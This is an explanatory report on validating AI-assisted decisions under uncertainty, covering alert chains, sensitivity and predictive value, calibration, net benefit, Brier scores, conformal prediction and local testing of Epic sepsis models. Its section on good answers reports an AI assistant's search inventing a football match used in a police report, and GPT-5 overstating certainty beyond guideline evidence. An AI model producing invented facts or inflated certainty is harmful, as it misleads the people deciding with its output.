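# How human operators validate AI-assisted decision systems operating under uncertainty

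## What is being validated when people decide with an AI system's help?

Hospitals, banks, courts and weather services use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help people make decisions whose results nobody can know in advance. The system produces a score, a label, a forecast or written advice, and a person decides what to do with it. For instance, a nurse decides whether to call a doctor, or a loan officer decides whether to lend. Validating this arrangement means finding out whether it leads to good decisions, which involves more than checking the software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, takes its definition of validation from an international quality standard. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines it as confirming, with objective evidence, that something meets the requirements "for a specific intended use". A system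 can therefore be validated only for a particular use. For example, evidence that a score identifies ward patients who need a doctor tonight does not show that it is fit for choosing who can go home tomorrow.

The designer is the organisation that builds and supplies the system. The operator is the organisation that uses it in its own decisions, such as a hospital or bank. The decision-maker is the person who receives the output and chooses what to do. A hospital that builds its own score is both designer and operator. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the designer is called a "provider" and the operator a "deployer" (European Commission, *Article 3*). The Act's term "operator" covers both, along with importers and distributors. Its term "validation data" has a narrower sense than validation in this report, referring only to data used to evaluate and tune a system during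 its development.

### One alert, from data to outcome

In an invented example, a 74-year-old woman is recovering from pneumonia on a general ward. At two in the morning, a nurse enters her breathing rate, pulse and blood pressure in the electronic record, next to the evening's blood results. From these data, an early-warning system calculates a 30% chance that she will get seriously worse within 12 hours. That is above the threshold, the level at which the hospital has chosen to act, so the system sends its output, an alert, to the doctor's phone. The doctor makes a decision to examine her now instead of on the morning round. He then acts on it by walking to the ward, where he finds early signs of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) and starts antibiotics. The outcome is that she is stable by breakfast.

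Any link in this chain can fail while the others work. Suppose the nurse, looking after a dozen patients, writes down a breathing rate of 16 without counting, when the true rate is 28. The system then calculates correctly from a false figure and sends no alert. The data can also be accurate but stand for the wrong thing. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians, describes a program that US health systems used to decide which patients should get extra care. Its designers had trained it to predict future costs as a stand-in for future need. Black patients had historically cost less than equally ill white patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the program passed over many of them even though its arithmetic was correct.

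Even with good data, the output can be poor if the system has never learned the pattern that matters and gives the woman a 4% risk. Or the output is right and the decision is wrong, because the doctor has already answered two false alarms that night and dismisses the third. Or he decides to go, but a cardiac arrest on another floor keeps him for two hours. Abdelqader and colleagues think that many more tools fail through bad implementation than through weak models, though they give no count to support this. Alerts come too late to help, sit deep in the record where nobody looks, or point to a risk without offering anything to do about it. A score can help patients only if someone acts on it. In the hospital trial *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, 2,906 admissions set off an alert, and staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of those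 patients (48.4%) within 24 hours. Review was optional and some of the other patients may well have needed nothing, so not all of the remaining cases were mistakes.

The last link, from decision to outcome, is the one people control least. The doctor may do everything right and the woman may still die of an unforeseeable blood clot. Another patient may recover without help even though he ignored the alert.

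This limits what any one test can establish. A designer's accuracy figure covers only the steps from data to output. Comparing deaths before and after the hospital started using the system covers every step, but if deaths don't fall, the hospital can't tell from the comparison which step failed.

### A good answer and a good decision

People tend to judge an AI system's output by how it reads, but its correctness and the soundness of the decision made with it also matter. An output is well expressed if it is clear and its tone fits the strength of the evidence. It is correct if it agrees with the facts, or with what later happens. A decision made with it is sound if it was the best available given what people could know at the time and how harmful each kind of error would be, regardless of the outcome. Cases that meet some of these standards but not others are more common than one might expect.

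In October 2025, West Midlands Police, in England, gave a local safety group a report on the risks of a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report described Maccabi's most recent match in Britain as a game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, and named the competition, but no such match had taken place. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that one interviewee attributed the error to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The group had first advised excluding visiting fans eight days before the report, so the invented match did not cause that advice, but the group meant to use the report to reconsider it.

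An AI system can also get the content right but word it with the wrong degree of certainty. In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) wrote short patient cases from 59 statements in European guidelines on bowel disease and put them to GPT-5, a language model (an AI system that produces text). Three specialists graded the answers. The content matched the guideline in 54 of the 59, but the wording suited the strength of the recommendation and its evidence in only 44. Where the guideline's own recommendation was weak, the wording was suitable in 5 cases out of 15. A doctor who reads a firm instruction where the guideline panel made a cautious suggestion gets the wrong idea of how far to trust it. Telling the model to take the strength of the evidence into account largely fixed the wording, which was then suitable in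 56 of the 59 answers.

Even advice that is well written and faithful to its references can lead to a bad decision. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose whether intensive-care patients should get high-flow oxygen through the nose or mechanical breathing support without a breathing tube, usually through a tight mask. The model had to justify each choice by citing the guidelines. Three critical-care doctors then reviewed 20 varied cases. The recommendation agreed with the guidelines in 19 of them, but the doctors agreed with the recommendation in 13. One reason they disagreed was that the model had missed conditions that can make a mask dangerous, such as vomiting blood. A doctor who followed such advice could put a mask on a patient who is vomiting blood, even though the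 text is clear, the reference is real and the guideline does recommend a mask for this kind of breathing failure.

That study reviewed old records, so no patients were harmed, and the seven disagreements were not all errors by the model. In some cases either treatment was acceptable, and the doctors did not always agree with one another. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024, and its instructions did not stress such dangers because the researchers planned to have doctors check for them at the bedside. A newer model would probably catch more of what is in the notes, but no model can use a fact that nobody has entered. Polished prose makes the gap harder to notice, a danger NEJM Clinician calls the "fluency trap".

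Stanford Hospital used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 that is recalculated every 15 minutes from 31 measurements. When a patient's score reached 65, an alert prompted the nurse and the doctor to meet and review a checklist of possible causes. The score alone was not very accurate at that threshold. In the hospital's own earlier test, only about one in five flagged patients went on to need more urgent care, and the score identified only about one in five of all the patients who did. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared patients whose highest score fell just below 65 with those whose highest score just reached it, two groups that should otherwise be much alike. Emergency-team calls, moves to intensive care and cardiac arrests, combined, were 10.4 percentage points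 less common with the alert.

That result needs some caution because the plausible range ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points, deaths did not change significantly, and two of the three events counted are actions that staff decide to take. Gallo and colleagues also stress that they tested the score, alert and meeting together. But operators use the whole package, and here a mediocre score with no explanation seems to have brought staff to the right bedside in time to help.

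### Counting right and wrong flags

Accuracy still matters, and a few measures of it come up repeatedly. An invented example with 1,000 hospital patients can introduce all of them. According to *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate, so the example assumes that 50 of the 1,000 do. The system flags 100 patients, including 30 of those 50.

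| | Got worse | Did not get worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases (patients who get worse) that the system flags, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Specificity is the share of the other patients that it does not flag, 880 of 950, or about 93%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, 30 of 100, or 30%. A doctor who answers the alerts notices the low positive predictive value, because seven in ten alerts are for patients who were not going to get worse. The system sends no alert for the 20 true cases it misses, so the doctor learns about them some other way.

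Plain accuracy, the share of all patients on whom the system was right, is 910 in 1,000, or 91%. That sounds good until one notices that a system which never flags anybody would be right about 950. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns of exactly this trap with rare conditions, and adds that predictive values shift with how common the condition is. The shift can be large. Keep the sensitivity and specificity of the invented system fixed and change only the number of true cases:

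| True cases per 1,000 | Caught | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 59 | 67% |
| 50 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 10 | 6 | 73 | 8% |
| 5 | 3 | 73 | 4% |

The number of false flags hardly changes across the last three rows, because almost none of the patients on those wards will get worse, and the system wrongly flags about 7% of those who won't wherever it runs. The number of true cases falls, so a smaller share of alerts is real. Staff who are used to roughly one real alert in three would find one in 13 on a ward with 10 true cases per 1,000. In practice, sensitivity and specificity can also vary between places, so an operator cannot simply calculate its own figure from the designer's.

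Discrimination measures how well the scores rank patients, so unlike the table, it does not depend on where the hospital sets the threshold. The AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination by comparing every patient who got worse with every patient who did not. It is the share of these pairs in which the patient who got worse had the higher score. An AUROC of 0.5 means the system ranks no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks perfectly. Here, 50 patients got worse and 950 did not, which makes 47,500 pairs. In 26,400 of them, only the patient who got worse was above the threshold, and in 1,400, only the patient who did not get worse was above it. In the remaining 19,700, both patients were on the same side of the threshold, so the table does not show which had the higher score. Depending on how the system ranked those pairs, the AUROC could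 be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.97.

A model can rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. For example, of the patients given a 30% risk of getting worse, about 30 in 100 should get worse. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between ranking and calibration with ADNEX, a model that estimates how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the order would stay the same, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would then be given a risk below 1%. The paper also warns that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to conclude that a model can guide decisions.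 That depends on how serious a missed case and a false alarm each are, which neither measure takes into account.

### Why the answer is 30% and not yes or no

Three kinds of uncertainty can lie behind the 30% on the doctor's phone. One is chance. Among many patients with the same age, illness and blood results, some get worse tonight and others do not, and even a perfect model could only give the right odds. Another is a gap in knowledge. The system may have learned from only a handful of people with this woman's rare lung condition, so 10% or 50% would have been nearly as reasonable a guess. More data of the same kind would narrow this uncertainty. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the first kind "aleatoric" and the second "epistemic", and adds that real-world use brings further uncertainty when cases differ from those in training. A system that learned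 from a large city hospital may now be running in a small rural one, or the laboratory may have changed its equipment, and the 30% on the screen would not show the difference.

Researchers disagree about whether such differences are a separate kind of uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) counts them as another gap in knowledge, about where the model is valid. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty, argues for three separate sources and questions whether chance and ignorance can be cleanly separated. That doubt is reasonable, because a better bedside monitor could let the doctor foresee some events that now look like chance. For an operator, the three-way split is more useful because the remedies differ. Nothing removes chance. A designer can often fill gaps in knowledge by collecting more of the same data, but more records from the city hospital may do little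 for the rural one, which has to test the system on its own patients.

Those patients also change after the test is over, so the system needs monitoring. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define monitoring as any measurement made once a system is in at least partial working use. They consider it necessary because tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and because many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input. Monitoring overlaps with validation, since one of its aims is to confirm that the system works under real conditions. But validation ends in a judgement that the evidence shows the system is fit for a particular use, and monitoring checks whether that judgement still holds. If the hospital starts admitting sicker patients and the share of true alerts rises from 30% to 45%,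 the operator has to ask again whether the alert threshold and the staff's response to alerts suit its current patients, even if the software has not changed.

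## How can a decision be judged when chance affects the result?

If a doctor visits every patient who has a 30% risk of getting worse, about seven in ten visits will turn out to be unnecessary. A hospital that judged each visit by its outcome would count most of them as mistakes, even if every visit was the right choice. People find it hard not to judge decisions this way. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one description, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the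 operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had known the same facts and taken the same risk in both cases.

The students might have suspected that the doctor knew more than the description included. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. In one gamble, a man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. After the first experiment, the researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count when judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure, but outcomes had still affected the ratings of those seven.

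Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) found the same effect when they repeated the bypass case with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person read only one ending. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect in psychology. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64 standard deviations.

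Outcomes are still useful evidence. A death can be a clue that the doctor overlooked something, and Baron and Hershey point out that people can learn the true odds from a series of similar decisions. But the series has to be long. Suppose one hospital loses 8% of its bypass patients and another loses 16%. Over ten operations, the better hospital has a 43% chance of no deaths and the worse one has a 17% chance, so ten operations without a death hardly distinguish them. Over 100 operations, the better hospital would average eight deaths, and its chance of having 16 or more would be below 1%.

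Even a long record of outcomes doesn't show how much each kind of error matters. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who assesses skin complaints from photographs sent in by patients. If a patient is more likely to have psoriasis than melanoma, a dangerous cancer, the doctor may still be right to follow up the case as a possible melanoma, because a delay could do so much harm. Counting only correct diagnoses would mark most such decisions as errors.

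### The probability at which acting is worthwhile

A simple rule combines the probability with the harms. Let B be the benefit of going to a patient who is getting worse, compared with staying away. Let C be the cost of going to a patient who is not, such as lost time and a longer wait for somebody else. If the probability that the patient is getting worse is p, the doctor gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. On average, going is worth pB − (1 − p)C. That is more than zero when

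p > C / (B + C).

If B is nine times C, the doctor should go whenever the patient's risk is above 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. In units of C, the loss from one wasted visit, going to a patient with a 30% risk gains 0.3 × 9 − 0.7 × 1 = 2 on average, while going to one with a 4% risk loses about 0.6.

Only the ratio of B to C matters, so nobody has to assign a value to a life. The rule also gives the ratio implied by an existing threshold. A hospital that acts at 20% is treating a missed case as four times as bad as a needless visit. At 5% the ratio is 19, and at 50% the two errors count equally. Anyone who chooses a system by its accuracy is also counting the two errors equally, usually without saying so. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 AI conferences. At two of the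 conferences, more than half of the papers that tested yes-or-no systems used accuracy. They point out that using accuracy in criminal sentencing would mean treating a wrongful imprisonment and a wrongful release as equally bad.

Doctors have worked through these ratios for ADNEX, the ovarian-tumour model described earlier, which can help surgeons choose between an advanced operation for cancer and a more conservative one. Van Calster and colleagues explain that the threshold doctors often recommend, 10%, means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a woman with cancer. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds ranging from 5%, which means accepting up to 19 needless operations per cancer, to 40%, which means accepting up to three for every two cancers. Researchers sometimes avoid such discussions by choosing the threshold at which sensitivity plus specificity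 is highest. Van Calster and colleagues reject this because it treats the two as equally important, which is almost never right in medicine.

### Comparing systems by net benefit

The same ratio can be used to compare whole systems. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Their measure, net benefit, is the number of true positives per case, minus the number of false positives per case multiplied by the odds at the threshold:

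net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t),

where n is the number of cases and t is the threshold. At a threshold of 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

The invented ward system from the previous section, here called the quiet system, flagged 100 of 1,000 patients and caught 30 of the 50 who got worse. A rival, the loud system, flagged 300 patients and caught 45. At a 10% risk threshold, the quiet system has a net benefit of 0.030 − 0.070 × 1/9, or 0.022, which is equivalent to finding 22 true cases per 1,000 patients with no false flags.

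| | Caught | False flags | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet system | 30 | 70 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| Loud system | 45 | 255 | 0.017 | 0.032 |
| Act on everyone | 50 | 950 | −0.056 | 0 |
| Act on no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The quiet system is better at a 10% threshold and the loud one at 5%. The loud system catches 15 more patients but raises 185 more false flags, about 12 for each extra patient. That is acceptable to a hospital with a 5% threshold, which tolerates up to 19 false flags per true case, but not to one with a 10% threshold, which tolerates only nine. Both systems here send alerts without probabilities, so moving the threshold changes only how heavily a false flag counts. A system that gives probabilities would also flag more patients at the lower threshold.

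A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. In this example, the two systems' curves cross at 7.5%. Below about 0.7%, missing a case is so much worse than a needless visit that the hospital would do best to check everyone. Above 30%, it would do better to ignore both systems. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, warn against using the graph to pick the threshold at which a favoured system looks best. The operator should first decide which thresholds are reasonable, given the harms, and then see which system does best across them.

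Using a system can be worse than acting on everyone. Vickers and colleagues cite a model for deciding which men should have a prostate biopsy, which had a lower net benefit than a biopsy for every man at raised risk because it underestimated the risk of cancer. ADNEX did slightly better than acting on everyone. In the test on 894 women, 434 had cancer. At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 414 of them along with 164 women whose tumours were benign, which gives a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for all 894 would have had a net benefit of 0.43, which is hard to improve on because nearly half the women had cancer. The model missed 20 cancers and would have spared 296 women a needless advanced operation. At this threshold, one missed cancer counts as much as nine needless operations, so the missed cancers offset 180 of those 296. The remaining 116 are equivalent to sparing 13 in every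 100 women the advanced operation without missing any cancers.

These figures show what a system could contribute if doctors acted on every flag and on nothing else. They don't include the work of running the system. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking whether an improvement is worth the trouble of collecting the data, especially if the system needs the result of an invasive test.

### Scoring the probabilities

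Net benefit depends only on whether each patient's predicted probability is above or below the threshold. An operator may also want to know how good the probabilities are, particularly if different decision-makers will use them with different thresholds. A common measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if the event happens and 0.8², or 0.64, if it does not.

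The second forecast may have been as good as the first. If the chance really was 80%, a perfect forecaster would score 0.64 one time in five. Over many such events, she would average 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. She would average 0.20 if she said 100% each time, and the same if she said 60%. On average, she does best by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

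Some reasonable-looking scores reward forecasters for overstating their confidence. If the penalty were the plain difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed an event was 80% likely would expect an average penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% but only 0.20 for saying 100%. Accuracy can mislead in a similar way. The probabilities from ADNEX were too low in the test, where 23% more women had cancer than the model predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected them, the Brier score improved but accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse. The correction raised sensitivity but lowered specificity, and accuracy gives a needless operation the same weight as a missed cancer.

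ADNEX still ranked the women well, and a system that moves to a new setting can likewise rank patients well but give them the wrong risks. Suppose a designer builds a system on wards where 5% of patients get worse, and a hospital runs it on a ward where 10% do. The system may still put the sickest patients at the top of the list, so its AUROC stays high. But patients to whom it gives a 6% risk might really have a 12% risk. If the doctor visits only patients whose estimated risk is at least 10%, he won't visit any of these patients, even though he should.

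This error barely changes the Brier score. For these patients the score would be 0.109, compared with 0.106 for correct probabilities, although the error reverses the decision for every one of them. Such errors can have little effect because, as Flores and colleagues explain, the Brier score is equivalent to averaging the harm from wrong decisions over every possible threshold from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each, and no doctor would use most of those thresholds. The score also depends on how common the condition is. Someone who always forecasts the average rate scores 0.25 if half the patients have the condition, and about 0.01 if one in 100 does. It therefore makes sense to compare Brier scores only on the same cases.

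### Sets of answers with a chosen success rate

Many decisions involve more than two possible answers, and an AI system's probabilities for them may be badly calibrated. Conformal prediction turns these probabilities into a set of answers that contains the right one at a rate the operator chooses, such as 90%. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to the examination of tissue samples. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the usual procedure, which needs only a few lines of code.

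Suppose a system looks at photographs of skin complaints and gives each of 20 conditions a probability. The operator collects 999 cases with confirmed diagnoses, none of which the designer used in training. The operator scores each case by subtracting from one the probability that the system gave to the true diagnosis, so a score near 0 means that probability was high and a score near 1 means it was low. The operator then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th, which is, say, 0.85. From then on, the system lists every condition that scores 0.85 or less, meaning those it gives a probability of at least 15%. A clear photograph might produce a list of one condition, while a blurred one with 40% for psoriasis, 30% for eczema and 20% for melanoma would produce a list of three.

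If the next patient is like the previous 999, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the list includes her diagnosis. The lists contain the right answer 90% of the time even if the system's probabilities are wrong, but a bad system's lists may be too long to be useful.

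The argument requires the new patient to be like the old ones, in the sense that shuffling the order of the cases would not change the probabilities. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable. If the clinic starts to see different patients or changes its camera, that assumption fails and the 90% may no longer hold.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average across all cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. A system whose sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B reaches its 90% target exactly, but is useless to everyone in group B. In practice, the usual method's sets tend to contain the right answer more than 90% of the time on easy cases and less than 90% on hard ones. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains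 that an exact 90% guarantee for each individual is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. An operator can instead calibrate separately for each group it cares about, but this takes more data, and the operator may not have enough cases for a small group. It also protects only the groups that the operator has thought to define.

The 90% is also an average over the different collections of cases that could have been used for calibration. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with about 1,000 calibration cases, the prediction sets will typically contain the right answer for between 88% and 92% of future patients. Fewer cases give a wider range, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the guarantee does not rule out an unusual calibration batch that produces sets missing the answer for nearly all future cases. So a doctor should not read "90%"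 as the chance that a particular patient's set contains the right answer. Hullman and colleagues found published medical applications that make this mistake by describing the sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty.

The guarantee is also a weaker test of forecasts than it sounds. *Marginally Useful* (Cotton, 2026) examines a common version for numerical forecasts, in which the system adds the same margin on both sides of its best estimate for everyone. A hospital might forecast each patient's stay to within four days. Nearly all the routine patients would leave within the range and many of the complicated ones would not, yet the range could still be right for exactly 90% of patients overall. Someone who could tell the two kinds of patient apart could keep winning bets against these forecasts. More data would not stop the losses, so the forecaster has to let the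 margin vary with the patient. Cotton limits the criticism to methods that use one margin or one pattern of errors for everybody, and considers conformal prediction often ideal when the aim is a reliable shortlist.

A shortlist that reads "psoriasis, eczema, melanoma" doesn't show a doctor whether melanoma has a 16% or a 60% chance, so she cannot apply the threshold rule. Hullman and colleagues note that such sets best suit people who want to guard against the worst case, which here means referring the patient. That may be right for melanoma, but a doctor who treated every list this way would refer many people with eczema. Calibrated probabilities are more useful to her if she can get them, because she can use them however she weighs the harms of different mistakes.

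### When people disagree about costs or cannot know the odds

Someone has to set B and C before the threshold rule can be used, and experts often disagree about them. For example, an older standard recommends tamoxifen, a drug that can help prevent breast cancer, above a 1.66% risk, while a US government panel recommends it above 3% and other publications use 2%. Flores and colleagues suggest scoring models only over the disputed range of thresholds. They compared four models on breast-cancer records, including one they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. Over all possible thresholds, that model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the other three. Between 1.66% and 3%, its average loss was about 18% lower than the others', so an operator who chose by the Brier score over all thresholds would have rejected the best model for this decision.

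If one system is best at every threshold in the range, the operator can adopt it without settling which threshold is right. ADNEX, for example, had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or no one at every threshold between 5% and 40%. If the curves cross inside the range, as they do for the quiet and loud systems, the operator has to choose and should be open about why. Fixing the range before seeing the results also helps. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* set a range of 5% to 30% in advance for referrals to an expert or for further tests. That range covers people who think a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless referral and people who think it is little more than twice as bad.

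Even with a range of thresholds, patients may disagree about which one to use. In prostate screening, two men may value survival equally but differ about how bad the side effects of treatment would be. Flores and colleagues point out that the standard net-benefit calculation gives a correctly treated cancer the same value for both men, even though the man who considers the side effects worse gains less from treatment. They argue that this makes net benefit hard to interpret when it is averaged over different people's thresholds. A decision curve can help a hospital choose a system, but each man still needs to discuss his own threshold with his doctor.

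A court that detains people above a 40% risk of reoffending accepts up to three needless detentions for every two that prevent a crime, even if nobody has stated that ratio. This is the usual reply to people who object to putting numbers on harms such as wrongful imprisonment. Vickers and colleagues add that someone who cannot tell whether 40% is high or low cannot use the prediction to make a decision. These points are a good argument for making the ratio public, but they do not show that the ratio is fair or that the court has the right to set it. Some actions may be unacceptable at any ratio. Net benefit also adds up harms across people, so it can favour a system whose false alarms fall mostly on one group.

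Another difficulty is that the rule treats each case on its own. If 25 patients are above the 10% threshold, an intensive-care unit with ten free beds cannot admit them all. Flores and colleagues treat this as a different kind of decision, judged by how many of the patients who get the ten beds really need them, so ranking patients correctly matters more than calibration. Similarly, a needless visit on the ward at night does more harm when more patients are waiting.

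Finally, there may be no trustworthy probability to compare with the threshold. For the woman with a rare lung condition in the previous section, 10% and 50% were almost equally reasonable guesses. If the threshold is 5%, the doctor should go whichever guess is right. If it is 20%, whether he should go depends on which guess is right, and it may be best to get more information first, for instance by asking the nurse to count her breathing rate again.

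When no more information is available, one option is the max-min rule, which means choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Applied strictly, the rule would send the doctor to almost every patient, since almost any of them could be developing sepsis. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) combines the rule with conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible outcomes, so that the decision-maker guards only against the outcomes in the set. The operator must still choose how often the set should contain the true outcome. Raising that rate from 90% to 99% makes the sets larger and the doctor more cautious, so the operator must still weigh missed cases against needless visits.

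## How do operators test a system before it influences decisions?

Local validation means testing a system in the operator's own setting, on its own cases. A hospital may have decided how many needless visits it would accept to reach one deteriorating patient in time, but it still has to find out how many the system would cause on its wards. It starts with the designer's evidence, then tests the system on past records, and then runs it on live patients without showing anyone the scores. If the results are promising, the hospital chooses a threshold, works out how many alerts staff would have to answer, and decides whether to switch the alerts on.

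Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly adopt tools such as the Epic sepsis model without testing them locally. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, builds the model into its software. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a higher risk of sepsis. Epic released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. By August 2025, according to the same paper, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still had version 1.

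### Checking the designer's evidence

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1. A hospital can judge whether a figure like that applies to its own plans only if it knows which patients the designer used for testing, what the designer counted as a true case and when the score was taken.

Epic's definition of a sepsis case was a warning sign about version 1 of its model. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped test the model there, explained that Epic had counted patients whose hospitals billed for sepsis, and had dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking out patients whom doctors are already treating, but hospitals wanted it to find the ones doctors had not yet noticed. Singh thought the definition didn't suit this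 use, but he did not think Epic had analysed its data wrongly.

The designer's patients may also differ from the operator's. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A cancer centre would have had good reason to discount results from a general hospital. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined independent tests of several Epic tools in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. They found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, lower than Epic's own figures. An Epic spokesperson replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of those tests evaluated first-generation models.

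Regulatory approval doesn't mean that a system's clinical effectiveness has been tested. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,357 AI medical devices by December 2025, but researchers had evaluated only three of them for clinical effectiveness, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026).

### Testing on past cases

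In a back-test, operators run the system on their own past cases and compare its outputs with what happened. For the ward alert in the earlier example, the hospital might take every adult who stayed on its wards last year, except those whose records the designer used in training. It would give the system each patient's record as it stood at each point in their stay and compare the scores with a list of the patients who got worse. A bank can do much the same with old loan applications, though it never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

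Reconstructing what staff knew at the time is surprisingly hard. A laboratory may finish a test at three in the morning on blood that a nurse drew at one, and the record may list the result under one o'clock. A back-test that uses this result for a two o'clock score gives the system information it could not have had. Choosing which patients to include can cause the same problem. A hospital that excludes everyone who was transferred to another hospital the next day is using knowledge that the night staff lacked. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on connecting models to live medical records, notes that this mistake is common when researchers select past cases and non-cases separately.

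Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 of the model on the records of 38,455 stays at Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. When set to alert at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays, including 843 with sepsis, for a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Only 183 of the 843 stays involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

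In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, published three years later, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) asked how much of the model's accuracy came from scores that arrived too late to help. They took the highest score from each of 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, first over the whole stay, then only up to the time the patient met the definition of sepsis. Finally, they also removed scores from after staff first ordered a relevant test or treatment, such as a blood culture or antibiotics.

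| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

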